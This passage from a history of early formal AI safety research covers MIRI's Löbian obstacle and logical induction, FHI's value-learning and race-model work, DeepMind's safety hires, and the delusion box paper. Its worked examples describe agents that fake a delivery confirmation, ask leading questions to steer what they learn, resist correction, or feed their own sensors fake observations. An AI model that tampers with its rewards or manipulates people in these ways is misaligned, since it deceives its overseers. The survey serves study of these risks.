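| 7 | L | Step 6 is exactly what L states |
| 8 | □L | T has just proved L |
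| 9 | φ | From steps 6 and 8 |

Let φ be "releasing this virus is safe". If T contained the principle the parent needs, step 1 would hold for φ, and T would prove that releasing the virus is safe. T would prove the same of every other action, so the agent would approve anything. A parent with a sound system lacks the principle, so it can't approve its twin on these general grounds. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

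The problem also matters for an agent that never builds a separate machine. Nik Weaver, a mathematician who had briefly visited one of the workshops, pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent about to edit its own code can't vouch even for the reasoning it used before the edit.

### Partial repairs

An obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. If T+1 is T plus the principle that T's proofs are correct, then an agent that uses T+1 can trust one that uses T, and an agent that uses T+2 can trust one that uses T+1. But a parent that starts with T+10 can have only ten generations of trusted descendants, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Starting from an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps.

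A cleverer attempt defines an action as "acceptable" if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can then prove, by definition, that if it proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including releasing the virus.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find systems that avoid the obstacle. One uses an endless series of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each trusts the next but not itself. In the simplest version, T0 can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T1 by raising all the numbers by one, so it ends up trusting itself and becomes inconsistent. To prevent this, they made T*n* trust the next system only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T0 can check this for any particular *n* but can't prove it for all *n* at once, so it can no longer turn every one of its proofs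 into a proof in T1.

Every agent in the series is then at least as strong as T, and each can approve the next. The drawback is that T0 implies that some number encodes a contradiction, and therefore that standard set theory is inconsistent. Soares admitted that nobody would want a real agent to behave this way.

Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol *k* for a whole number that the system has no information about. If *k* is greater than zero, the system may trust its own proofs, but only with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. When the successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for at least *k* − 1. Since *k* can be arbitrarily large, an outsider can see that the trust will last for any chosen number of steps. It is less clear what *k* would mean to the agent.

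Weaver replaced proof with "assertibility", which lets a system verify its own soundness in a limited sense. He found that this worked better for justifying a single action than for delegation, where the parent agent has to endorse every judgement its successor might make. One workaround was to use the second agent only to prove theorems and never let it act, which is safe enough but gives up on autonomous successors.

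These repairs show that the obstacle is not absolute, but none is a design for a working agent. Real systems rarely prove anything before they act, and an agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need the principle that created the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this objection and answered that many of the same paradoxes reappeared in early probabilistic logics, and that self-modification might call for something close to the certainty of proof.

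Löb's theorem also helped show that programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Bárász, Christiano, LaVictoire and others studied programs that play the game after reading each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" satisfies the condition in step 1 above and is provable by Löb's theorem. FairBot still defects against a program that always defects.

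### Probabilities for unproved statements

MIRI's best-known mathematical result was about logical uncertainty. In September 2016 Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor published *Logical Induction*, on how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. For example, a person who can't calculate a distant digit of π would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 because the digit is a fixed fact.

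The five researchers treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit. A trader who sells one share on each of ten digits collects $3 and typically pays out $1, for a profit of $2, and can repeat this indefinitely. The market satisfies their criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

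They proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day it simulates a growing number of traders and sets its probabilities as prices that leave them almost no opportunity for profit. These probabilities settle over time and in the limit obey the laws of probability. If a computer can quickly list a series of theorems, the algorithm learns to give them high probabilities about as quickly, even when the proofs take far longer to find. It also learns to trust its own future probabilities, roughly the kind of trust that a logical agent could not have in its own proofs.

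The guarantees apply only in the long run and don't limit how wrong the algorithm might be on a given day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, but it changed MIRI's priorities. A commenter on the Less Wrong page *Löb's theorem* remembers the Löbian obstacle as a major focus at MIRI until perhaps 2016 and much less important afterwards.

### Machine learning and the later change of course

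In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on the assumption that advanced AI might resemble the machine learning systems of the time. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, set out eight problems, including how a person could supervise a system that knows more than they do, how to limit a system's side effects, and how to build one that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. These problems were much closer to mainstream research than Löb's theorem was. But Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, and MIRI did little more with the agenda.

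From 2017 to 2020 the institute concentrated on new lines of research that involved more engineering. It kept much of this work private for fear of speeding up AI progress. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed".

Work on Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant connected the field's problems by treating the agent as part of its world. They described the tiling problem as one case of delegation, in which an agent depends on a later agent that may be more capable than it is. This happens when a person builds an AI, when an AI builds a better one, and when an agent learns for many years.

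In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had decided that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The success of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to listen. Demski announced his departure that August. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. By early 2026 MIRI had largely returned to the outreach it had given up for mathematics in 2013, and was also pointing donors to its technical governance team.

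Others later took up the mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referring sentences, and proposes two that don't. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not show that they would approve similar successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to tiling and sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

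## The Future of Humanity Institute's technical AI work

FHI came to AI safety through philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding and hired three researchers. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics of cognitive enhancement (improving memory, attention and other mental abilities). The fullest history of the institute is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

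According to Sandberg, the early staff felt a lot of pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as scholarship. They sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. Academics from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels and had to be able to understand a candidate's work. By July 2007, less than two years after it opened, the institute had produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, few of them related to AI.

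Bostrom and his colleagues had long considered AI a possible threat to human survival, but it wasn't yet a core part of their research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom started a book about such threats. The chapter on AI grew so long that it became its own book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. An AGI study group at the institute discussed his drafts, and some of its discussions led to separate papers. Meanwhile, the institute was winding down its work on enhancement because AI and global catastrophes had come to seem more important.

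The institute then hired two people to work on technical AI safety. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, joined in September 2011, according to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. He had written a technical report for the institute in 2010 on making an agent indifferent to certain events. Daniel Dewey joined in 2012. He had studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google, according to a biography from TEDxVienna.

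### An agent that is unsure what to value

Dewey wrote his best-known paper, *Learning What to Value*, for the Singularity Institute before he took his job at Oxford, and published it in the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference. He started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 theory that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. If that happened, the fate of human values would depend on the goals of the resulting machines.

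Dewey proposed an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is the right one and learns about it from evidence. With the notation slightly changed, it chooses its action in cycle *k* like this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\; u(h)$$

Here *h* is one possible complete history, up to the end of the agent's life, and *h*<sub><k</sub> is the part that has already happened. The first *P* is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*<sub>k</sub> now. To calculate it, the agent must also predict its own later actions. Each *u* is a candidate utility function, and *P*(*u* | *h*) is the probability that *u* is the right one, given all the evidence in *h*. The inner sum is the candidates' average score for *h*, weighted by these probabilities. A reward maximizer would use the total reward received in *h* instead of the inner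 sum.

The agent weighs the candidate utility functions by the evidence it will have at the end of the history, which may be much better than what it has now. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's agent, illustrates this with a drone that has to bring a woman a sandwich. One candidate gives 1 for a delivery to her home and 0 for anything else, and the other does the same for her workplace. The drone considers them equally likely. It can check her calendar first, which is right 90% of the time, but the delay lowers utility by 0.1 under both candidates.

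| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Fly to her home | 0.5 |
| Fly to her workplace | 0.5 |
| Check the calendar and fly where it points | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The drone checks the calendar. If it evaluated its plans using today's even mixture of the two candidates, every delivery would be worth 0.5 wherever it went, and checking would only subtract 0.1, so it would never find out where she was.

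If a delivery drone maximized reward and was rewarded when the customer tapped "received" on her phone, it would fake the tap if it could and skip the flight. Dewey's agent would treat the tap only as evidence about what she wants. If the drone faked the tap, its history would also include the faking, so under a sensible rule for evidence, the tap would not count. Both candidate utility functions assign 0 to a history in which no sandwich arrives, so the drone would gain nothing by cheating.

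### What the formula leaves open

That argument depends on a sensible rule for evidence, which Dewey's formula doesn't provide. The designers have to supply both the list of candidates and the rule *P*(*u* | *h*). If the customer is at the gym, and the drone only has candidates for home and work, no amount of evidence will lead it to her. The rule is probably harder to write than the list, because it has to specify what every possible history implies about human values, including histories in which the agent has lied to or pressured people.

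The candidates also need a common scale. If the numbers in the "home" function were ten times larger, the drone would fly to her home even when it was 80% sure she was at work, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1.

More fundamentally, the inner sum is itself a fixed rule that gives each history a number, so Dewey's agent is an ordinary utility maximizer with an unusually complicated utility function. It can change its opinion about the candidate utility functions, but it has the usual incentive to resist correction, in this case of its rule for weighing evidence.

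A bad rule can also give the agent a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be at work or at home. Deliveries to her workplace always succeed, those to her home fail half the time, and the drone's rule is to believe whatever she replies to a message. If it simply asks where she is, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it can word the question so that she always replies "at work", its expected utility is 1. It will therefore ask the leading question, and she will get no lunch when she is at home.

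In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents have this incentive and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the drone's case, a better rule would also remove the incentive. If the drone learned nothing from a reply it had engineered, the candidates would stay at 50% each, so asking the leading question would have an expected utility of only 0.5, less than asking honestly. More generally, an agent can't gain by steering its own learning if none of its actions changes the probability it expects, on average, to end up giving each candidate. Correct reasoning about a fixed fact always has this property, but a hand-written rule may not.

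Bostrom used Dewey's formalism in *Superintelligence*. A post from an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 21*, called Dewey's paper the main thing written on value learning in AI safety. The paper is a short conference paper, so that description mostly shows how few people were working on the subject. *The Value Learning Problem*, a later MIRI paper, explored how a system might learn goals from labelled examples, and what could go wrong. It argued that a superintelligent system would need detailed knowledge of what people value to do even simple tasks safely.

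### Philosophers and mathematicians

The institute's researchers didn't have to teach, and they held few meetings except to discuss ideas. In the early 2010s they moved into larger rooms, where whiteboards surrounded a central space they called the "whiteboard panopticon". The journalist Tom Ough, whose history *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is based on interviews, reports that one researcher was briefly overjoyed because he mistakenly thought he had solved AI safety.

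Much of the early AI work was informal argument. In 2012, for example, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered how people might control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Other work relied more on mathematics. Sandberg cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its skill minus that level. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2, because above that level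 the lower chance of winning would outweigh the benefit of a safer victory. Five teams will each choose 1/5, which raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%.

If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, which averages 1/3. The average probability of disaster is about 67%, higher than when both teams were ignorant. Armstrong and his co-authors found this surprising, since one might expect openness about progress to make a race safer. The model is very simple, and real teams can negotiate or face regulation, but people could easily have missed the effect in an informal discussion.

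The institute's technical work moved closer to machine learning after Owain Evans joined in 2015. Among other things, he studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour when they have limited time, knowledge or self-control. This is part of what Dewey's rule for evidence would have to do. A program that assumes people always choose what is best for them would infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke.

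Jan Leike joined the Future of Humanity Institute from Hutter's group in 2016. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists among his work that year a measure of how thoroughly a reinforcement learner has explored the environments it might be in. He and Evans also worked with David Krueger and John Salvatier on agents that must give up some reward to see what rewards they receive. These agents face much the same choice as the drone with the calendar. Leike soon moved to DeepMind but remained an associate of the institute.

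Evans and his co-authors presented two papers at NIPS workshops that year. Sandberg writes that the institute's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. The researchers were again writing to satisfy outsiders, this time people who might one day build advanced AI.

### The freeze and the closure

The institute grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, including associates and support staff. Only a few did technical AI safety research. The others worked on AI policy, biotechnology, ethics and the long-term future, or ran the office. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, and its largest team studied AI governance. That team left the university in 2021 to become an independent organization.

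By then the institute was in serious trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it, and an administrator made that number a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford".

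In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, with occasional exceptions. By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Oxford still claimed credit for the institute's research in its submission to the 2021 REF, the national assessment of British universities, which said that Bostrom's book had improved understanding of how to control a superintelligent machine. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

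Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admits that he and his colleagues neglected university politics. Some of Ough's sources were more critical. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that being uncooperative kept doing it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized his management. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and did more conventional academic work, outlasted FHI, so the faculty's rules alone probably don't explain the closure.

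Another possible factor in the closure was a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it with an apology in January 2023, after learning that someone else was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him that it no longer had the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Publicly, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

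## DeepMind and the movement of people between the groups

Shane Legg, a former student of Hutter's, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, an activist who had known Hassabis since childhood. Over the next decade several more of Hutter's students took jobs there, and Hutter joined in 2019. DeepMind was a regular partner of the Future of Humanity Institute in technical safety work, and it kept growing while the institute lost staff in its last years. Legg had started an internal group for people interested in AGI, and in 2023 TIME reported that about 600 employees, roughly a quarter of the company, belonged to it.

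### From Lugano to London

Legg told TIME that his interest began when he was a software engineer and read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and took this seriously enough to go back to university. In 2002 he came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he and his former boss, Ben Goertzel, popularized. The physicist Mark Gubrud had independently used it in 1997.

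Legg's doctorate was on Hutter's theory, which makes no use of the brain. His interests shifted towards neuroscience when he became a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London (UCL). In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, he wrote that he had come across far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that it had helped to clarify his thinking about the future of AI. He lectured in Oxford the following March, and argued in his abstract, in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), that the emerging picture of the brain's architecture offered useful ideas for designing an AGI.

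What we know of how DeepMind's founders met comes from later profiles, which agree that Legg and Hassabis got to know each other at UCL. TIME gives the year as 2009. The most detailed account is Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, for which he spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, though Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Hassabis had closed his games studio in 2005 and taken a doctorate at UCL on memory and imagination, because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build an AGI.

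According to Hodson, Hassabis first showed DeepMind's name in public in August 2010, in the corner of a slide at MIRI's Singularity Summit, and officially founded the company on 15 November. He had spent a year trying to get invited to the summit, mainly to meet a potential investor.

In his talk, Hassabis rejected two established approaches to AGI. Researchers who tried to write out all the rules of thought had failed, he said, because the brain's workings were too subtle. Those who tried to copy the brain's physical networks were studying it at the wrong level, like someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel by taking a computer apart and studying its transistors. He wanted to imitate the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to generalize from them.

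In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI. DeepMind therefore had some contact with all three other groups within about two months of its official founding. Sandberg recalls that an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was circulating at the conference.

### What the founders said about the danger

Legg had been warning audiences about AGI before DeepMind existed. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. On his last slide, titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario", he drew two conclusions from three assumptions about the state of the world by then. In a blog post two days later, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, Wood (2009) treated that slide as the climax of the talk.

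But he disagreed with MIRI about what to do. In 2009 he wrote that the institute seemed to be betting on a single, centrally coordinated design that had to be provably correct, and that this was almost certain to fail. He preferred an organization that would fund several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. In 2011 he described safety research as a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought theorists could usefully work on some questions in advance, but that abstract analysis would be shaky until people understood concretely how an AGI would work.

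On that view, building AI systems is part of learning how to make them safe. The view also suited Legg, who had just started a company to build AGI. But he was open about the risk. When asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, he said he didn't know, and that it might be 5% or 50%. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

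Legg told TIME that in job interviews he also talked about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong. He wanted to see how candidates reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. These recollections are from 2023, when such worries were far more respectable, but they fit what Legg said publicly in 2009 and 2011.

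### The conditions of the sale to Google

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. A spokeswoman would not discuss the terms, but AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited other reports that put the price at $400 million to $500 million. Hodson later gave a figure of $600 million.

There is good evidence from 2014 that DeepMind's founders wanted some form of ethical oversight. An MIT Technology Review profile of Hassabis that year, quoted by 9to5Google, reported that he was setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. From this description, the board could have been purely advisory.

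Hodson described a much stronger arrangement. According to a person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. A second anonymous source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement, but told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

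The plan for a board is well documented, but the evidence for its legal power comes from one unnamed source. Even if that source was right, the safeguard applied to a technology that did not yet exist, so nobody could tell from DeepMind's ordinary work for Google whether it would be effective. If the board included the founders, they would also have been partly supervising themselves.

### The first safety staff

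TIME wrote that Legg had led DeepMind's technical AGI safety team since the company's founding. In *#23*, a podcast interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Jan Leike said the team was still "very small" when he applied, around 2016, and that DeepMind was just building it up. All three DeepMind founders interviewed him.

Laurent Orseau, co-author of the delusion box paper, was working at DeepMind by 2016. Victoria Krakovna joined the safety team that year, after a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. In 2014 she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Safety became regular work for several DeepMind employees only about five or six years after the company began. In 2018 Leike said the team was still small, which he blamed on a shortage of people who had a doctorate in machine learning and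 wanted to work on safety. He thought the field lacked people far more than money.

The small team made up for its size partly by working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 researchers from DeepMind and the institute met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau summarized his work on models of agents. Owain Evans led a discussion of a new paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, in which a robot has to serve a person's goals without initially knowing them. The partnership also produced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and the institute's Stuart Armstrong.

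The details of the meetings come from the institute's own annual review, and the institute had reason to stress its links with a famous company. But Leike, at DeepMind, confirmed that the two groups worked together, and he kept visiting the institute. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at a safety discussion in its offices in January 2018. The institute met with MIRI less often, though ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop in May 2016.

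Leike's best-known early project at DeepMind was a collaboration with OpenAI, a newer laboratory in San Francisco. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) dealt with goals that are hard to write down, such as getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. It had three parts:

1. A person watched two short video clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.
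2. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to predict how the person would rank other behaviour, and turned its predictions into rewards.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.

The robot learned the backflip, but the method could fail if people stopped giving feedback while training continued. The robot's movements would drift away from those people had judged, and the reward predictor would keep giving confident scores that were no longer reliable. In some cases the robot learned very strange behaviour that scored well. This failure was an experimental example of a problem in Dewey's value learning formula, where a bad rule for interpreting evidence leads the agent to the wrong goal.

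Three of the paper's six authors had earlier ties to the groups in this history. Legg and Leike had studied under Hutter, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI had attended MIRI's November 2012 workshop.

### Thirteen careers

The table lists posts held by these people and by others who wrote formal safety papers or worked closely with those who did. The last column gives the year each person started the post or a year in which they are known to have held it.

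| Person | Origin | Moves | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctorate under Hutter in Lugano, 2003–2008 | UCL by 2009; DeepMind, 2010 | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Joel Veness | Doctorate at the University of New South Wales, with Hutter as a co-supervisor | University of Alberta; DeepMind by 2015 | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Laurent Orseau | AgroParisTech, Paris | DeepMind by 2016 | Google DeepMind (2023) |
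| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU | University of Alberta by 2016; DeepMind by 2020 | Google DeepMind (2024) |
| Jan Leike | Master's degree in Freiburg, doctorate under Hutter at ANU | Future of Humanity Institute for about six months in 2016; DeepMind; OpenAI, 2021 | Anthropic (2024) |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU | DeepMind, about 2018 | Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Daniel Filan | Undergraduate at ANU | Intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2016 | Doctoral student at Berkeley (from 2016) |
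| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate at Harvard | Future of Life Institute, 2014; DeepMind, 2016 | Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Stuart Armstrong | Doctorate in mathematics at Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Aligned AI, a company he co-founded (2022) |
| Daniel Dewey | Software engineer at Google | Future of Humanity Institute, 2012 | Open Philanthropy (from 2015) |
| Owain Evans | Doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Future of Humanity Institute, 2015 | Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley (2025) |
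| Paul Christiano | Doctorate at Berkeley | MIRI workshop, 2012; OpenAI, 2017; Alignment Research Center, 2021 | US AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Marcus Hutter | IDSIA, 2000 | ANU by 2007; DeepMind, 2019 | Google DeepMind (2026) |

People often had contact with a group well before they joined it. Evans attended a research seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute in May 2012, three years before he took a job there. Some also stayed connected to a group after they left, as Leike did in Oxford and Hutter did at ANU.

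### Who trained people and who hired them

Hutter trained more of these thirteen people than anyone else. Six of the other twelve had studied with him. Five of those six ended up at DeepMind, and the sixth, Filan, went to Berkeley. Eight of the thirteen worked at DeepMind at some point, counting Hutter himself and Legg, a founder.

The Future of Humanity Institute mostly hired people who had trained elsewhere. Armstrong, Dewey and Evans were on its research staff for years, while Leike stayed about six months and Filan was an intern. Dewey was still there in early 2015. By then he had helped draft a list of research priorities with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity*. Of the five, only Leike then went to DeepMind. None of the thirteen took a permanent research job at MIRI.

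Almost everyone who moved between Canberra and London went to London. DeepMind could pay far more than a university, and it spent £200 million on staff in 2017. Hodson also reported that researchers liked being free of academic pressures, though some complained that they needed several layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. Few people left the company in those years.

Much of the network depended on a few people. Hutter connected six of the others to one another, and Legg connected Hutter's students to DeepMind. According to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, hiring took up much of Legg's time, and TIME credits Legg with recruiting Hutter. Leike was the only one of the thirteen to hold research posts at three of the four groups. Without Leike and the two pairs who worked across the Oxford–London link in other ways, the theorists would have had contact mainly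 through conferences and each other's papers.

These thirteen people are on the list because they wrote safety papers or moved between places where people did. The list is therefore not evidence that most of Hutter's students worked on safety, or that most of DeepMind's staff came from the network.

### Was universal AI a training ground for DeepMind?

At least four of the six students and postdocs who wrote most often with Hutter in Canberra between 2010 and 2016 later worked at DeepMind: Lattimore, Leike, Everitt and Peter Sunehag.

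The claim is much weaker from DeepMind's point of view. The company had around 400 employees when NZEdge wrote about Legg, so even ten people from Hutter's group would have been 2.5% of the staff. The founders had also chosen a different approach by then. Legg had turned to neuroscience, and Hassabis wanted to imitate the brain's methods. DeepMind's 2015 program, which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, was a neural network and not an approximation of AIXI.

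The Atari program did have something in common with Legg's measure of intelligence, which rewards an agent for doing well in many environments instead of one. Legg had said in 2011 that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them. The Atari program learned from raw perception but couldn't transfer, so it had to learn each game from scratch. Universal AI may have influenced what DeepMind counted as progress more than how its systems worked.

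Veness's career shows how hard it is to credit a single group with training DeepMind's researchers, since the University of Alberta has at least as good a claim. He led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man, and was later an author of the 2015 Atari paper. In between, he worked at Alberta, where he helped build the collection of Atari games that researchers used to test learning programs. That experience was at least as relevant to his job at DeepMind as his work on AIXI. David Silver, another author of MC-AIXI-CTW, took his doctorate at Alberta and went on to lead DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Lattimore also came through Alberta, and DeepMind later opened an office there.

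The people from Hutter's group also did different jobs at DeepMind. Leike and Everitt worked on safety, Veness on learning algorithms, Lattimore on the theory of choosing between options with unknown payoffs, and Sunehag on teams of agents that learn to cooperate. Orseau, who had written about universal AI but was not Hutter's student, did both safety and other research. Hutter joined as a senior researcher nine years after the company began, too late to shape its early direction. Krakovna, one of the first safety hires, had no background in universal AI.

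DeepMind researchers continued to draw on the theory. In 2023 Hutter, Veness and Orseau co-wrote a paper showing that large language models trained mainly on text can also compress images and sound. A good predictor is also a good compressor, an idea that underlies Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Hutter was still at Google DeepMind in 2026. Leike had left for a competitor, OpenAI, in 2021 and moved to another, Anthropic, in 2024.

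## Contributors outside the main institutes

Several people wrote early formal safety papers without a post at any of the four groups, including Mark Ring and, before he joined DeepMind, Laurent Orseau. Orseau had been an associate professor at AgroParisTech, a life sciences institute in Paris, since 2007. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Lugano institute that Hutter had left for Canberra. In 2011 they wrote two companion papers, which are the first two in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of that year's AGI conference, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks.

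Both papers start from AIXI, an agent that acts on its world from outside, where the world cannot damage it. Ring and Orseau removed this protection in stages and asked how different agents would behave.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau modeled tampering by splitting each action into two parts. One part goes to the world, and the other is a small program that the delusion box runs on the observation that comes back. Initially, this program leaves observations unchanged. The box represents any way an intelligent machine might learn to control its own sensors.

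The reward-seeking agent overwrites its reward with a constant 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged, so unlike a human drug user, it can still see and reason as well as before.

The goal-seeking agent scores only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten cycles in the real world, but the box could fake the same observations in three. Actually reaching the goal is then worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. If *P* is the probability that the box exists, faking is worth at least *P* × 2<sup>−3</sup>, so the agent will use the box once *P* passes 1/128. For example, a robot that has to climb a mountain, and checks its progress by camera, would put a picture of the view from the top in front of the camera.

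The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out possible worlds that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so learning a world with a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> may take about 1,000 mistakes. But if the worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the agent needs only about 20 mistakes to become confident that it has one. It can then feed itself a perfectly predictable sequence.

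The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose eight equally likely worlds remain, and a lamp behind a door is red, green, blue or white, with each color occurring in two of the worlds. Opening the door rules out six worlds. If the agent programs the box to show it a red lamp, it will see red in all eight worlds and rule out none of them.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau explained that an agent seeking knowledge can't give itself new knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge might be the only worthwhile goal with this property, but he wasn't sure. This goal also removes the standard reinforcement learning problem of how to divide time between exploring and collecting rewards, since exploring is all the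 agent does.

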